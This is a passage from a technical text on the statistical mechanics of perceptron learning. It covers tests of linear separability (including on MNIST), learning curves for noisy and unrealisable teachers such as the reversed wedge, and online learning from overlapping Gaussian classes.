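The calculations so far assume that a perceptron produced the labels. A real task provides only a finite sample for testing this assumption. If no hyperplane divides a set of correctly labelled examples, the rule behind them is not linearly separable, but finding such a hyperplane is only weak evidence that the rule is separable unless there are enough examples.

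### How often random labels are separable

*Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (Cover, 1965) calculates how many randomly labelled examples a decision surface can separate. For hyperplanes through the origin, this means counting how many of the 2^P possible labellings of P points in N dimensions they can produce. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N of them are linearly independent.

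Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number of separable labellings, C(P, N), by adding one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first P points. If one of the hyperplanes that produce it passes through the new point, a slight tilt puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives

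C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1)

and the solution is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "P − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to N − 1. Cover and Efron trace the underlying theorem to Jakob Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Ludwig Schläfli, who generalised it.

Dividing the count by 2^P gives the chance that random labels are separable. This chance equals the probability that P − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce at most N − 1 heads, so at P = 2N it is exactly one half. With N = 100, random labels are almost certainly separable at P = 150, and at P = 250 the chance is below 0.1%. As N grows, the drop at P = 2N becomes a sharp threshold, the same one Gardner found by calculating volumes.

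Gardner's method also covers separation with a margin. Coolen (2021), in *Modelling of Complex Real-World Systems*, derives the largest α at which random labels are separable with margin κ:

α(κ) = 1/E[(κ + z)₊²]

Here z is a standard Gaussian variable, and (u)₊ equals u when u is positive and zero otherwise. The formula gives 2 at κ = 0 but only 0.52 at κ = 1, where every example must lie at least one standard deviation of the weighted sum from the hyperplane. Separation with a wide margin is therefore much better evidence of a real rule than separation with no required margin.

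Coolen uses the result to warn medical researchers. Given four patients with 60 gene measurements each, a perceptron finds a "prognostic signature" that predicts every outcome, and it finds another when the outcomes are shuffled among the patients.

The threshold of 2 assumes that both labels are equally common, which is usually not the case when a test compares one class with all the others. In *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, Candès and Sur (2018) calculated that with a 90/10 split, random labels stay separable up to P/N ≈ 3.9. In their simulations with 4,000 examples, every data set was separable below about 3.6 and none was above about 4.2.

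Well above these thresholds, a separable sample is evidence that the rule is close to linear. The classical d/P bound limits the error of any perceptron that fits all the examples, whatever the rule is, so the rule can differ from such a perceptron on only a small share of inputs.

### The linear-programming test

An exact test asks whether weights w and a threshold term b exist that satisfy

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

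These linear inequalities form a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that solvers handle in polynomial time. Here there is nothing to minimise, so the solver only has to decide whether a solution exists. Any positive number could replace the 1 on the right, because w and b can be scaled up together. The basic model's hyperplane passes through the origin, so an exact test of that model omits b.

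Both answers come with a proof. If a separating hyperplane exists, it can be checked against the examples. If none exists, Farkas' lemma guarantees that some weighted average of the positive examples equals some weighted average of the negative ones. *On the combinatorics of the 2-class classification problem* (2017) states the condition geometrically, saying that a sample is separable exactly when the convex hulls of its two classes do not meet. For XOR, one class is (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the other is (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0), so no hyperplane can separate them, because that point would have to lie on both sides.

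Running the perceptron rule until it stops making mistakes can prove that a target is linearly separable, but not that it isn't. On separable data the rule makes at most (R/m)² corrections, where R is the length of the longest input and m is the distance from the best hyperplane to its nearest example. But m is unknown and can be arbitrarily small. With R = 10, the rule could need a million corrections if m = 0.01 and a hundred million if m = 0.001. So however long the rule has run, the next pass through the data might produce no mistakes.

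A support vector machine with a large penalty for mistakes has a similar weakness if the solver stops at an approximate solution. Hajnal (2025), in *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, chose linear programming for this reason. Computing the convex hulls directly is impractical because the time can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. *A New Sufficient & Necessary Condition for Testing Linear Separability* (2024) proposes another exact test, based on spheres, which also measures how separable two sets are. Its abstract describes the method as faster than existing tests, but Hajnal's linear program was four to eight times faster on the nine pairs of digit sets Hajnal compared. The two methods ran on similar processors but used different software.

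### The MNIST digits

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, and published claims conflict on whether it is linearly separable. Hajnal ran the linear program on every pair of digits and on each digit against the other nine.

| Set | Separable digit pairs | Digits separable from all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Training set (60,000 images) | 38 of 45 | 0 of 10 |
| Test set (10,000 images) | 45 of 45 | 7 of 10 |
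| Both together | 38 of 45 | 0 of 10 |

In the training set, the digit 8 is not linearly separable from 2, 3 or 5, the digit 3 is not separable from 2 or 5, and the digit 9 is not separable from 4 or 7. The digits 0, 1 and 6 can each be separated from any other single digit, but not from all nine others at once. This is possible because each pairwise separation can use a different hyperplane. Testing each pair in the training set took less than 25 seconds, and each one-against-the-rest test took at most three and a half minutes.

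Someone who tested only the 10,000 test images would have concluded that every pair of digits follows a linear rule. Hajnal attributes this result to the small sample. The counts for 2 and 3 do not support explaining it by the random-label threshold. Each image has 784 pixels, so α is 15.4 for the 12,089 training images of these two digits and 2.6 for the 2,042 test images, both above 2. By Cover's count, the chance that a hyperplane with a threshold would separate 2,042 images with random labels is about 5 × 10⁻²⁶. Some pixels are blank in every image, which makes the chance even smaller.

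The threshold therefore shows that the test labels are not random with respect to the pixels, which was already clear. It does not give the number of examples at which the real labels stop being separable. For the digits 2 and 3, that number lies somewhere between the two ratios, and running the linear program on random subsets of increasing size would locate it. Gardner's problem concerns random points, whereas real classes form structured sets, as *Simplified derivations for high-dimensional convex learning problems* (2024) points out. Images of the same digit resemble each other, so a hyperplane that has most of them on one side tends to have the rest there too.

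The same reasoning applies to separating one digit from the rest. The test set then has α = 12.8, more than three times the threshold for random labels with a 90/10 split, yet seven of the ten digits are linearly separable from the others.

The same seven pairs, and no others, were inseparable after the test images were added. Hajnal infers that for each of the other 38 pairs, some hyperplane classifies both the training and test images perfectly and could in theory be found. But a student trained only on the training images has no way to pick that hyperplane from its version space, so the result doesn't imply perfect generalisation.

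### Three reasons why a sample may not be separable

A negative result rules out the basic theory but does not determine what should replace it. It has three common causes, and each requires a different correction to the learning curve.

The labels may be noisy even if the rule is linear. For example, a careless annotator might mislabel 1% of inputs, regardless of where they lie. The teacher is still a perceptron, but the theorist has to add these errors to the model of how the teacher produces labels.

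The rule may give every input one correct label but have a boundary between the labels that is not a hyperplane, as in XOR. Giving the perceptron the product x₁x₂ as an extra input makes XOR linearly separable, because the product is −1 exactly when one input is true and the other false. The rule is unrealisable for a student without that input.

The classes may also overlap, so that the same input can come from either. For example, no boundary of any shape separates men from women if height is the only input. To model this case, the theorist has to replace the structureless inputs of the basic model with one cloud of inputs for each class.

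The linear program gives the same result in all three cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. If experts label the same inputs again and disagree with the first labels at a similar rate everywhere, the labels are noisy. If they disagree mostly near the boundary, overlap is more likely. If they always agree, the rule is probably curved, and adding products of inputs should reduce the error on held-out examples.

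The error has to be measured on held-out examples because extra inputs also make it easier to separate the examples by chance. Cover found that a family of surfaces with d adjustable parameters can separate up to about 2d randomly labelled examples. A quadratic surface over 784 pixels has about 308,000 parameters, so it could separate up to about 617,000 randomly labelled images in general position. The MNIST training set is about a tenth of that size, so a perfect quadratic fit to it would be no evidence about the shape of the rule.

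Noise and overlap can be hard to distinguish even in principle. If inputs come from two equally likely Gaussian clouds, centred at m and −m with unit variance in every direction, the probability that an input x belongs to the first is 1/(1 + exp(−2m·x)). This is exactly a linear rule with noise that decreases with distance from the boundary. The difference is that the inputs form two clusters here and none in the basic model.

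Noise and overlap can affect only a few MNIST images, since Hajnal quotes a best published test accuracy of 99.91%. But a few images are enough to make a sample inseparable, so the negative results do not show how curved the boundary between a 2 and a 3 is.

It is therefore useful to know how far a sample is from being separable. In *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out that the largest separable subset contains exactly the fraction of examples that the best linear classifier gets right. They also propose a related measure based on differences between points of the two classes, but computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. A practical substitute is to let each inequality fall short and minimise the total shortfall, which is again a linear program. Every misclassified example falls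 short by at least 1, so the total is an upper bound on the smallest possible number of mistakes.

### How much noise a separable sample can hide

Candès and Sur calculated when a sample is separable although its rule is not. They assumed Gaussian inputs and a logistic model, in which the label y is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β₀ − γz)). Here z is the teacher's weighted sum, scaled to variance one, γ is the strength of the signal, and β₀ makes one label more common than the other. For large N and P, a sample is almost certainly separable if N/P exceeds

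minimum over t₀ and t₁ of E[(t₀y + t₁yz − Z)₊²]

and almost certainly not if N/P is smaller. Z is another standard Gaussian variable, independent of the rest.

Candès and Sur studied logistic regression, which fits this model by maximum likelihood. If the sample is separable, lengthening the weight vector of a separating hyperplane always increases the likelihood, so the fit has no finite solution without a penalty on large weights. Weights that keep growing during unpenalised training can therefore be a sign that the sample is separable.

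Their proof uses the fact that only one component of the input affects the label. The other N − 1 components are random numbers unrelated to the label, and the student can combine them to correct the examples that the teacher's direction gets wrong. With enough of these components, the student can correct every such example. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to many other models with two labels and to elliptical input distributions.

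The argument also covers a perceptron teacher whose labels are flipped at random with probability p. If both labels are equally common, the formula reduces to a minimum over a single angle η between 0 and π/2:

N/P = minimum of [p + (1 − 2p)(η − sin η cos η)/π]/sin²η

| Share of labels flipped | Sample separable up to α ≈ |
|---|---|
| 50% (random labels) | 2 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 5% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 6.7 |
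| 0.1% | 14.8 |

A network with 1,000 inputs can thus fit 2,900 examples perfectly even if about 290 of them have the wrong label. The last row is also relevant to negative results. Its α of 15.4 is the ratio for the training images of 2 and 3. At that ratio, one wrong label in a thousand, or about 12 in 12,089 images, would be enough to make a Gaussian sample inseparable.

Logistic noise is easier to fit than random flips because most of the labels that disagree with the sign of z lie close to the boundary, where a small change in the weights can correct them. At γ = 2, about 22% of labels disagree, and samples are separable up to α ≈ 2.9. If the same share of labels were flipped at random, the limit would be 2.3.

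### Harder images and the features of trained networks

Exact tests on harder image collections are rare, partly because the linear program needs a lot of memory. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) instead used a linear support vector machine to separate one whole collection from another. It separated MNIST from a set of clothing images, but with CIFAR-10 and SVHN it misclassified about 18% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 15% of the SVHN house numbers. Error rates this high make it very unlikely that a separating hyperplane exists, but they don't rule one out.

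*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) found that no cat image in the CIFAR-10 training set is a weighted average of the 5,000 dog images, and vice versa. This is weaker than linear separability, because the two convex hulls could still meet at a point that is not an image in either class. The test is also easy to pass, since 5,000 random points in 3,072 dimensions usually would.

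The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier whose inputs are the features that the earlier layers compute. The basic theory could therefore apply to the features even if it fails for the raw inputs. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, trained a vision transformer on 100,000 images in 200 classes. For each class, they searched for a hyperplane separating its features from those of all the other classes. In every block of the trained network, they found one for 177 classes. For the other 23, the best hyperplane left one to four images on the wrong side.

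These leftovers are the same in all 12 blocks, and they add up to 40. The network's training accuracy of 99.98% means about 20 mistakes. Both numbers would fit a data set in which about 20 images appear twice under different labels. Each pair would force one mistake and leave one image on the wrong side for two classes, which gives two leftovers. No network could then separate these classes, and the cause would be the labels or overlap rather than a curved boundary.

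The 177 successes are less impressive than they look. Labels can be separable by chance even though, as Wei and colleagues note, the features have fewer dimensions than there are images and a hyperplane therefore cannot fit every possible labelling. Each class contains only 0.5% of the images, and for a split this uneven, Candès and Sur's formula puts the random-label threshold at P/N ≈ 33. The ratios in the experiment were well below this, at 5.2 and 1.3 depending on the layer, so if the features were Gaussian, 500 images chosen at random would also be separable from the rest.

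Tests on untrained networks confirm that features can be separable without learning. Wei and colleagues found that between 65 and 111 classes, depending on the block, were already separable before training. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) reports the same for small networks with 128 units per hidden layer and synthetic data in two classes. In all five trials, the hidden features were linearly separable at random initialisation and stayed so throughout training.

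In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect properties of a text, such as sarcasm, from the features in each layer of a language model. They found that the labelled features are often nearly linearly separable, yet on some tasks the classifiers were right only about 70% of the time on new texts. A useful check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the separability test. If the shuffled sample is also separable, the original result is no evidence of a linear rule.

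## Recalculating the curve for a teacher the student cannot match

Schmid and Murray object that a perceptron teacher can only produce linearly separable rules. A theorist can remove this restriction by changing only the teacher. If both weight vectors have the standard length, the student's weighted sum h and the teacher's weighted sum z are still jointly Gaussian with covariance r, however the teacher turns z into a label. The generalisation error is therefore still a function of r, though no longer arccos(r)/π. For an unrealisable rule, this function never reaches zero. Its minimum is the residual error of the best possible perceptron, and many learning rules end up with an error well above it.

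One number determines how Hebb's rule and the perceptron rule respond to a new teacher:

c = ⟨yz⟩/√(2/π)

This is the average product of the label y and the teacher's weighted sum, relative to its value for a noiseless perceptron teacher. It is 1 for that teacher and 0 for random labels. Under Hebb's rule the student's component along the teacher grows c times as fast as before, while the random walk at right angles to the teacher stays the same. The angle θ between student and teacher therefore follows

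tan θ = (1/c)√(π/(2α))

The perceptron rule changes the weights in proportion to (y − sign(h))x, which is zero when the student's output matches the label. The average change along the teacher's direction is proportional to c − r, so at any constant learning rate the overlap settles at r = c. After that, more examples don't improve the student, even if a better one exists.

### Labels flipped at random

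Suppose the teacher is an ordinary perceptron, but each of its labels is wrong with probability p. The underlying rule is still linearly separable, and c = 1 − 2p. Copelli (1997) distinguishes two errors. The generalisation error ε compares the student with the true rule, and the prediction error compares it with the noisy labels. The prediction error equals p + (1 − 2p)ε, so it cannot fall below p even for a perfect student.

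Hebb's rule still reaches ε = 0, but needs 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many examples as before, or 56% more if a tenth of the labels are wrong. The perceptron rule does much worse. Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima derived its final overlap of 1 − 2p in *On-line learning of non-monotonic rules by simple perceptron*. The student's generalisation error levels off at 6.4% with 1% noise and at 20.5% with 10% noise. The error approaches these values exponentially fast, so a flat learning curve does not show that the student has found the best weights.

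The Gibbs student needs a new definition, because for large α no student fits every noisy label. The natural replacement is a random draw from the posterior distribution. Each training error multiplies a student's posterior probability by p/(1 − p), so for p = 0.1 a student with one more error is nine times less likely. In the language of physics, the student has a temperature T = 1/ln((1 − p)/p), and a student's probability is proportional to exp(−(number of training errors)/T). The teacher is again statistically equivalent to a random student, so the Nishimori condition holds, q equals r, and the final equation changes only slightly:

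r/√(1 − r) = (α/π)(1 − 2p)² E_t[ exp(−rt²/2) / K(t√r) ], with K(u) = p + (1 − 2p)H(u)

For p = 0.1 and α = 20 this gives an error of 6.3%, compared with 3.1% without noise. For large α the error is about 1.30/α instead of 0.625/α. It still falls as 1/α, but the student needs about twice as many examples to reach the same error.

This result requires knowing p. Copelli studied multilayer networks that learn online from noisy examples, and found that a wrong estimate of the noise level can reduce or destroy the student's ability to generalise.

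### A teacher with a reversed wedge

The second teacher makes no random mistakes, but its output is not a monotonic function of z:

y = sign[z(a − z)(a + z)]

The label is the sign of z when |z| is below a, as before, and the opposite sign when |z| is above a. Three parallel hyperplanes separate the labels, but a perceptron has only one. Physicists call this a reversed-wedge teacher and use it because the single number a controls how far the rule is from linear. The teacher is an ordinary perceptron at a = ∞ and an ordinary perceptron with all labels reversed at a = 0.

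A student perfectly aligned with this teacher is wrong whenever |z| exceeds a. This happens for 4.6% of inputs at a = 2 and 31.7% at a = 1. For other overlaps, the student's weighted sum at a given z is Gaussian with mean rz and standard deviation s = √(1 − r²), so

error = 2∫₀ᵃ φ(z) H(rz/s) dz + 2∫ₐ^∞ φ(z) H(−rz/s) dz

where φ is the standard Gaussian density. The slope of this function is simpler than the function itself:

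d(error)/dr = [2 exp(−a²/(2s²)) − 1]/(πs)

If a is above √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, the slope is negative everywhere, so a better-aligned student always makes fewer errors. For smaller a, the error has a second minimum at r = −√(1 − a²/(2 ln 2)), where the student points more or less away from the teacher. Below about a = 0.8, this minimum is lower than the one at perfect alignment.

At a = 0.5, for example, an aligned student is wrong on 61.7% of inputs and an exactly opposite one on 38.3%. The best student is tilted 25° from the opposite direction (r = −0.905) and is wrong on 28.6%. The tilt helps because the opposite student mislabels every input with |z| below 0.5. These inputs lie close to the teacher's hyperplane, so a modest tilt of the student's hyperplane corrects many of them, while most inputs with large |z| remain correctly labelled. The rule is hardest for a perceptron near a = 0.8, where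 the best student has an error of about 42%.

### What the online rules learn from the wedge

For this teacher c = 1 − 2exp(−a²/2), which is 0.73 at a = 2, zero at a = 1.18 and negative for smaller a. Substituting c into the results for the two rules gives their final errors.

| a | Aligned student | Best perceptron | Hebb's rule | Perceptron rule, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 7.0% |
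| 2 | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 68.3% | 48.6% |
| 0.5 | 61.7% | 28.6% | 38.3% | 30.9% |

At a = 2, Hebb's rule reaches the lowest possible error, while the more refined perceptron rule ends with an error six times as high. At α = 5, Hebb's rule has an error of 25.4%, already below the perceptron rule's final value. According to Inoue, Nishimori and Kabashima in *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules*, the online AdaTron rule is the worst of the three here, although it is the best for large data sets when the teacher is a perceptron. AdaTron makes its largest corrections after its most confident mistakes. For a well-aligned student, those mistakes are on inputs beyond the wedge, which no perceptron in that position can classify correctly.

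Lowering the learning rate makes the perceptron rule work if a is above 1.18. With the best schedule, its error at a = 2 approaches 4.6%, exceeding that limit by 0.23/√α, compared with 0.55/√α for Hebb's rule. For a perceptron teacher, the same kind of schedule gave an error of 1.27/α. Learning is slower here because 4.6% of the examples keep producing corrections even when the student is almost perfectly aligned, and the student can only average them out. A student with 1,000 weights needs about 545,000 examples to come within one percentage point of its residual error.

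For small a, more data can make Hebb's rule worse. At a = 0.5, the student's overlap r with the teacher falls towards −1, passing its best value at α ≈ 12, so the error falls to 28.6% and then rises back to 38.3%. At a = 1, the error falls to 47% and then rises to 68%, which is worse than guessing.

One remedy is to shrink all the weights slightly at every step, which stops the student at an intermediate overlap, but the right amount of shrinkage depends on a, which is unknown during training. Another is to query the teacher only on inputs that lie on the student's current hyperplane. On average, the labels there move the student in the direction that lowers its error, so it stops at a minimum without using the value of a. For a between 0.8 and 1.18, this is not the lowest minimum. At a = 1, the student stops at an error of 47%, although 31.7% is possible.

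Under Hebb's rule, the wedge at a = 2 is equivalent to a perceptron teacher with 13.5% of its labels flipped, because c is the same for both. The equivalence fails when the student reuses a stored set of examples. Inoue and Coolen (2001), in *Dynamics of online Hebbian learning with structurally unrealizable restricted training sets*, solved that case exactly and found that no level of random flipping reproduces the distribution of the student's weighted sums on its training inputs. Their simulations, with 5,000 and 10,000 inputs, agreed with the solution.

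### When no student fits every example

With an unrealisable rule, the version space becomes empty once α is large enough. If a tenth of the labels are flipped, this happens at α ≈ 3.0. Candès and Sur's argument also applies to the wedge, because the wedge's labels depend on only one component of the input. It gives a limit of α ≈ 2.6 for a = 2 and exactly 2, the same as for random labels, for a = 1.18.

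The annealed approximation does not show when a training set has become impossible to fit. With 10% of labels flipped, a student with error ε fits each example with probability 0.9 − 0.8ε, and the annealed calculation for students that fit every example gives an error of 5.3% at α = 20. That figure describes only very rare training sets, because at that α no student fits every example in a typical one. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* reports that the high-temperature limit, another simple approximation, also generally fails to predict the shape of the learning curve when the rule is unrealisable.

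The same paper found that the generalisation error does not always rise with the training temperature. For a realisable rule, any training error means that the student differs from the teacher. With noisy labels, a student trained at zero temperature adjusts its weights to fit wrong labels, and a little randomness in training can prevent this. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* had already considered this benefit of thermal noise in 1989. *Phase transitions in the generalization behaviour of multilayer perceptrons* treats the student's noise level as adjustable and examines why leaving some training examples misclassified can help.

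An empty version space also undermines the assumption of replica symmetry, which was safe while the solutions formed a single convex region. A student that cannot fit every example has to misclassify some, and different choices of which to misclassify lead to separate regions of weight space. Physicists call this failure of the assumption replica symmetry breaking. The simplest correction, one-step breaking, replaces q with two overlaps, one for students in the same region and one for students in different regions. West (1996) used it in *Threshold induced phase transitions in perceptrons* to count the errors of a perceptron beyond its capacity.

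In the most severe cases, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby found spin-glass phases, in which high barriers separate many equally good minima of the training error. Two training runs on the same data can then produce quite different students, and a formula for the best students may not describe the ones a training algorithm finds.

For the wedge, Watkin and Rau calculated the curve of the student with the fewest training errors in 1992, for moderate α. Inoue and colleagues later covered all α in *A Simple Perceptron that Learns Non-Monotonic Rules*. The student does reach the residual error of the best perceptron for every a, but the route varies:

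- Above a ≈ 1.53 the overlap rises smoothly, and the excess error shrinks as 1/α.
- At a = 1.3 the error drops suddenly at α ≈ 14.7. The poor state remains metastable until α ≈ 24.2, so an algorithm could stay stuck in it until then.
- At a = 1 the drop comes at α ≈ 47, and the poor state never becomes unstable.
- Below a ≈ 0.8 there is no jump, and the excess shrinks only as α^(−2/3).

The last rate is slower because both labels are about equally common near the hyperplane of a tilted best student. Each example there gives little information about where the boundary should be. When the best student is aligned with the teacher, inputs just on either side of its hyperplane have consistently opposite labels, which locate the boundary precisely. Inoue and colleagues assumed replica symmetry, and both jumps occur far beyond the point where the version space becomes empty, so the values of α are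 approximate.

Convex loss functions avoid these complications. *Learning curves for Soft Margin Classifiers* (Risau-Gusman and Gordon, 2002) analyses students that minimise the hinge loss, or its squared version, plus a penalty on large weights. This objective has a single minimum for any labels, so every successful run ends at the same student, but that student may be a bad one. Any component of the weights perpendicular to the teacher only adds noise to yh, which raises the average of a convex loss. With unlimited data, the student therefore points either along the teacher or directly away from it, depending on the sign of c. At a = 1, c is negative, and the hinge, logistic and square losses all give an error of 68.3%, although a perceptron with an error of 31.7% exists.

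### Teachers with more inputs or finer weights

A teacher can also be a perceptron with more inputs than its student. Sporre (1995), in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave the teacher M inputs and the student only N of them. The missing inputs add many random terms to the teacher's weighted sum, all unrelated to the inputs the student receives. For the student, the total of these terms is Gaussian noise added before the teacher takes the sign. If the student receives 90% of the inputs and the teacher's weights are all equal in magnitude, the variance of this noise is one ninth of the variance of the part of the sum from the student's inputs.

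If the student sees N of the teacher's M inputs and γ = √(N/M), the error is arccos(γr)/π, where r is the student's overlap with the visible part of the teacher. Even at r = 1, an error of arccos(γ)/π remains. This residual error is 3.2% for a student that sees 99% of the inputs, 10.2% for one that sees 90% and 25% for one that sees half. If the student sees almost none of the inputs, the labels look random and the problem becomes Gardner's storage problem.

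Sporre studied networks with weights of ±1. If the teacher is noiseless and the same size as the student, the error drops suddenly to zero at α = 1.245. The drop comes later if the teacher has slightly more inputs than the student. In Sporre's calculation with one-step replica symmetry breaking, it occurs at α = 1.29 when the student receives 99.8% of the teacher's inputs and at α = 1.64 when it receives 99.4%, and it no longer takes the error straight to the lowest value the student can reach. Below about 99%, the error falls smoothly, with no sudden drop.

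In the same calculation, assuming replica symmetry can greatly change the result. The excess error shrinks as ln(α)/α under that assumption, but much faster, as (ln(α)/α)², with one-step replica symmetry breaking.

A teacher may instead have the same inputs as the student but finer weights, which researchers call the mismatched-weight problem. If the teacher's weights are Gaussian and the student's must be +1 or −1, the best student copies the sign of every teacher weight, which gives an overlap of √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 and a residual error of 20.6%. Watkin found that, for this problem, choosing the student to minimise its expected generalisation error works better on large data sets than conventional training and is much easier to simulate. Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, found three qualitatively different kinds of learning curve for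 students with discrete weights, depending on the architecture and the source of the examples.

### Learning from a teacher that is itself wrong

In all these cases the student learns from the same rule used to test it, but in other cases it learns from another network that only approximates that rule.

Under the perceptron rule, the weights of a student learning from a wedge teacher never stop moving around the teacher's direction, although their overlap with the teacher stays constant. In *Statistical Mechanics of Linear and Nonlinear Time-Domain Ensemble Learning*, Miyoshi and Okada averaged copies of one student saved at different times, which partly cancels the wandering parts of the weights. At a = 2, averaging two copies from widely separated times reduces the error from 28.5% to about 23%, and averaging ten reduces it to about 14%.

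A second student can do this averaging without storing copies. In *Statistical Mechanics of On-line Learning when a Moving Teacher Goes around an...*, Urakami, Miyoshi and Okada trained one student on a wedge with a = 0.5 and used its answers as labels for another. With a low enough learning rate, the second student temporarily made fewer errors on the true rule than the first, although it was never trained on true labels. Both ended with the same error.

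This improvement is possible because the intermediate network's mistakes vary over time. If the network permanently lacks part of the rule, averaging cannot restore it. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analysed this case as a model of distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. In their model, the true rule, the teacher and the student are all small networks with one hidden layer and continuous outputs. The true rule's hidden units are all affected by a factor of strength δ that the teacher lacks.

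Hara and Hino prove that δ has no effect on training or on the squared error between student and teacher, while the student's error on the true rule always rises with δ. The first result is almost true by construction, since the student never sees anything that depends on δ. The calculation also shows that, for a true rule with many hidden units, the gap between the two errors grows roughly in proportion to the number of units. With 12 hidden units and δ = 0.15, the gap is about 0.27, while the largest students reproduce the teacher with an error of about 0.09. Enlarging the student barely changes the gap. If the student copies the teacher perfectly, the gap equals the teacher's error on the true rule.

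These numbers come from simplified equations rather than from trained networks. One simplification prevents the student from learning the weights specific to individual teacher units, so the gap is exactly zero at δ = 0 even though the teacher and the true rule still differ. Hara and Hino acknowledge that the full equations could give a small positive gap. Either way, someone who monitors only how well the student imitates the teacher cannot detect what the teacher has missed, and needs some labels from another source.

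### The choice of teacher

The student-teacher framework can therefore also handle rules that are not linearly separable, so the objection is wrong about what physicists can calculate. A weaker version still holds, because an unrealisable rule can depart from a perceptron in many ways and the theorist has to pick one. A noiseless perceptron teacher requires no such choice, since it is defined by its direction alone, which does not affect the curve when the inputs are random.

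To see how much this matters, we can set the three teachers so that the best perceptron predicts exactly 95.4% of each teacher's new labels. The table shows errors on new labels, including any noise.

| Teacher | Samples separable up to α ≈ | Hebb's rule at α = 20 | Perceptron rule, constant rate, final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger teacher, student sees 98% of inputs | 13 | 9.9% | 6.4% |
| Perceptron with 4.6% of labels flipped | 3.9 | 13.2% | 17.0% |
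| Reversed wedge, a = 2 | 2.6 | 16.2% | 28.5% |

The order follows from where the best student's errors lie. With a larger teacher, they are close to the hyperplane, where they do little damage. With flipped labels they are spread evenly, and with the wedge they are all far from the hyperplane. Risau-Gusman and Gordon saw the same dependence in their soft-margin students, whose learning curves differed greatly between rules but had similar shapes for both versions of the loss.

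To select a learning curve for a real task, the theorist thus needs to know both the accuracy of the best linear classifier and which inputs it gets wrong. A held-out sample can show whether those inputs lie near the classifier's boundary or far from it.

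## Recalculating the curve for overlapping classes

A theorist can also drop the teacher altogether. Schmid and Murray did this by first assigning each example a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and then drawing its input at random from that class's own cloud of points. The clouds are usually Gaussian, which means they have no edges and always overlap to some extent, so even the best possible classifier makes mistakes.

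### The smallest possible error

Suppose the clouds have centres μ and −μ and the same variance σ² in every direction, so that both are round. The best classifier of any kind assigns each input to the nearer centre. Its boundary is the hyperplane halfway between the centres, and it makes a mistake when the random part of an input carries it more than a distance |μ| towards the other cloud. With H(z) again the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, this gives

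minimum error = H(|μ|/σ)

If the centres are two standard deviations apart, |μ|/σ = 1 and the minimum error is 15.9%. At four standard deviations it is 2.3%.

With no teacher, the overlap r is the cosine of the angle between the student's weight vector and μ. If the student's hyperplane passes through the origin, its error is H(r|μ|/σ) instead of arccos(r)/π. The new function is much flatter near perfect alignment. At |μ|/σ = 1, a student with r = 0.9 has an error of 18.4%, only 2.5 percentage points above the minimum, whereas with a perceptron teacher the same overlap gives an error 14.4 points above the minimum of zero.

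### Schmid and Murray's flow equation

Schmid and Murray study online logistic regression. Let S(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), and let ỹ be 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. After each example, the weights change by

η[(ỹ − S(w·x))x − λw]

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of a penalty on large weights. The output S(w·x) is the probability that the student gives to the positive class, so the correction is largest after a confident mistake.

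To average over the random examples, the derivation tracks the probability distribution of the weight vector over all possible training histories. It expands the effect of one small update on this distribution, measures time t as the learning rate η times the number of updates, and lets η go to zero. In this limit, only the average update affects the distribution. If training starts from one definite weight vector, the weights follow a smooth path, dw/dt = ⟨update⟩/η, with the average taken over both clouds.

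The online theory for a perceptron teacher described the student with two numbers in the limit of infinitely many inputs. This flow equation follows all N weights and holds for any N, so each cloud can have its own mean and covariance. However, it holds only for an extremely small learning rate η, so it leaves out the random effects of order η² that limit an online student in a large network.

For two round clouds the equation becomes

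dw/dt = Fμ − Gσ²w − λw

The first term pulls the weights towards μ, and the other two shrink them. To obtain F and G in closed form, Schmid and Murray replace the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the error function. With b = σ|w|√(π/8) and A = √(π/8) μ·w/√(1 + b²), logistic learning has

F = H(A) and G = exp(−A²/2)/(4√(1 + b²))

In the reward-based version, the student answers +1 with probability S(w·x) and −1 otherwise, and learns only whether its answer was right. The update, a standard method called REINFORCE, makes an answer more likely if its reward exceeded the average. The same calculation gives

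F = 4T(A, 1/√(1 + 2b²)) and G = exp(−A²/2) erf(A/√(2 + 4b²))/(2√(1 + b²))

where T is Owen's T function, an integral that most scientific software can evaluate. In simulations with the true logistic curve, both kinds of student stayed close to the predicted paths.

### How noise changes the speed of alignment

Shrinking a vector does not turn it, so for round clouds only F changes the student's direction:

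dr/dt = F|μ|(1 − r²)/|w|

F is the average size of the corrections. In logistic learning, that is the average probability the student gives to the wrong answer. Once the student points to the correct side, more noise produces more mistakes, which increases F and makes the student turn faster. Noise also keeps the weight vector short, so each correction turns it further. This agrees with Schmid and Murray's finding that greater noise in all directions speeds up alignment under supervised learning.

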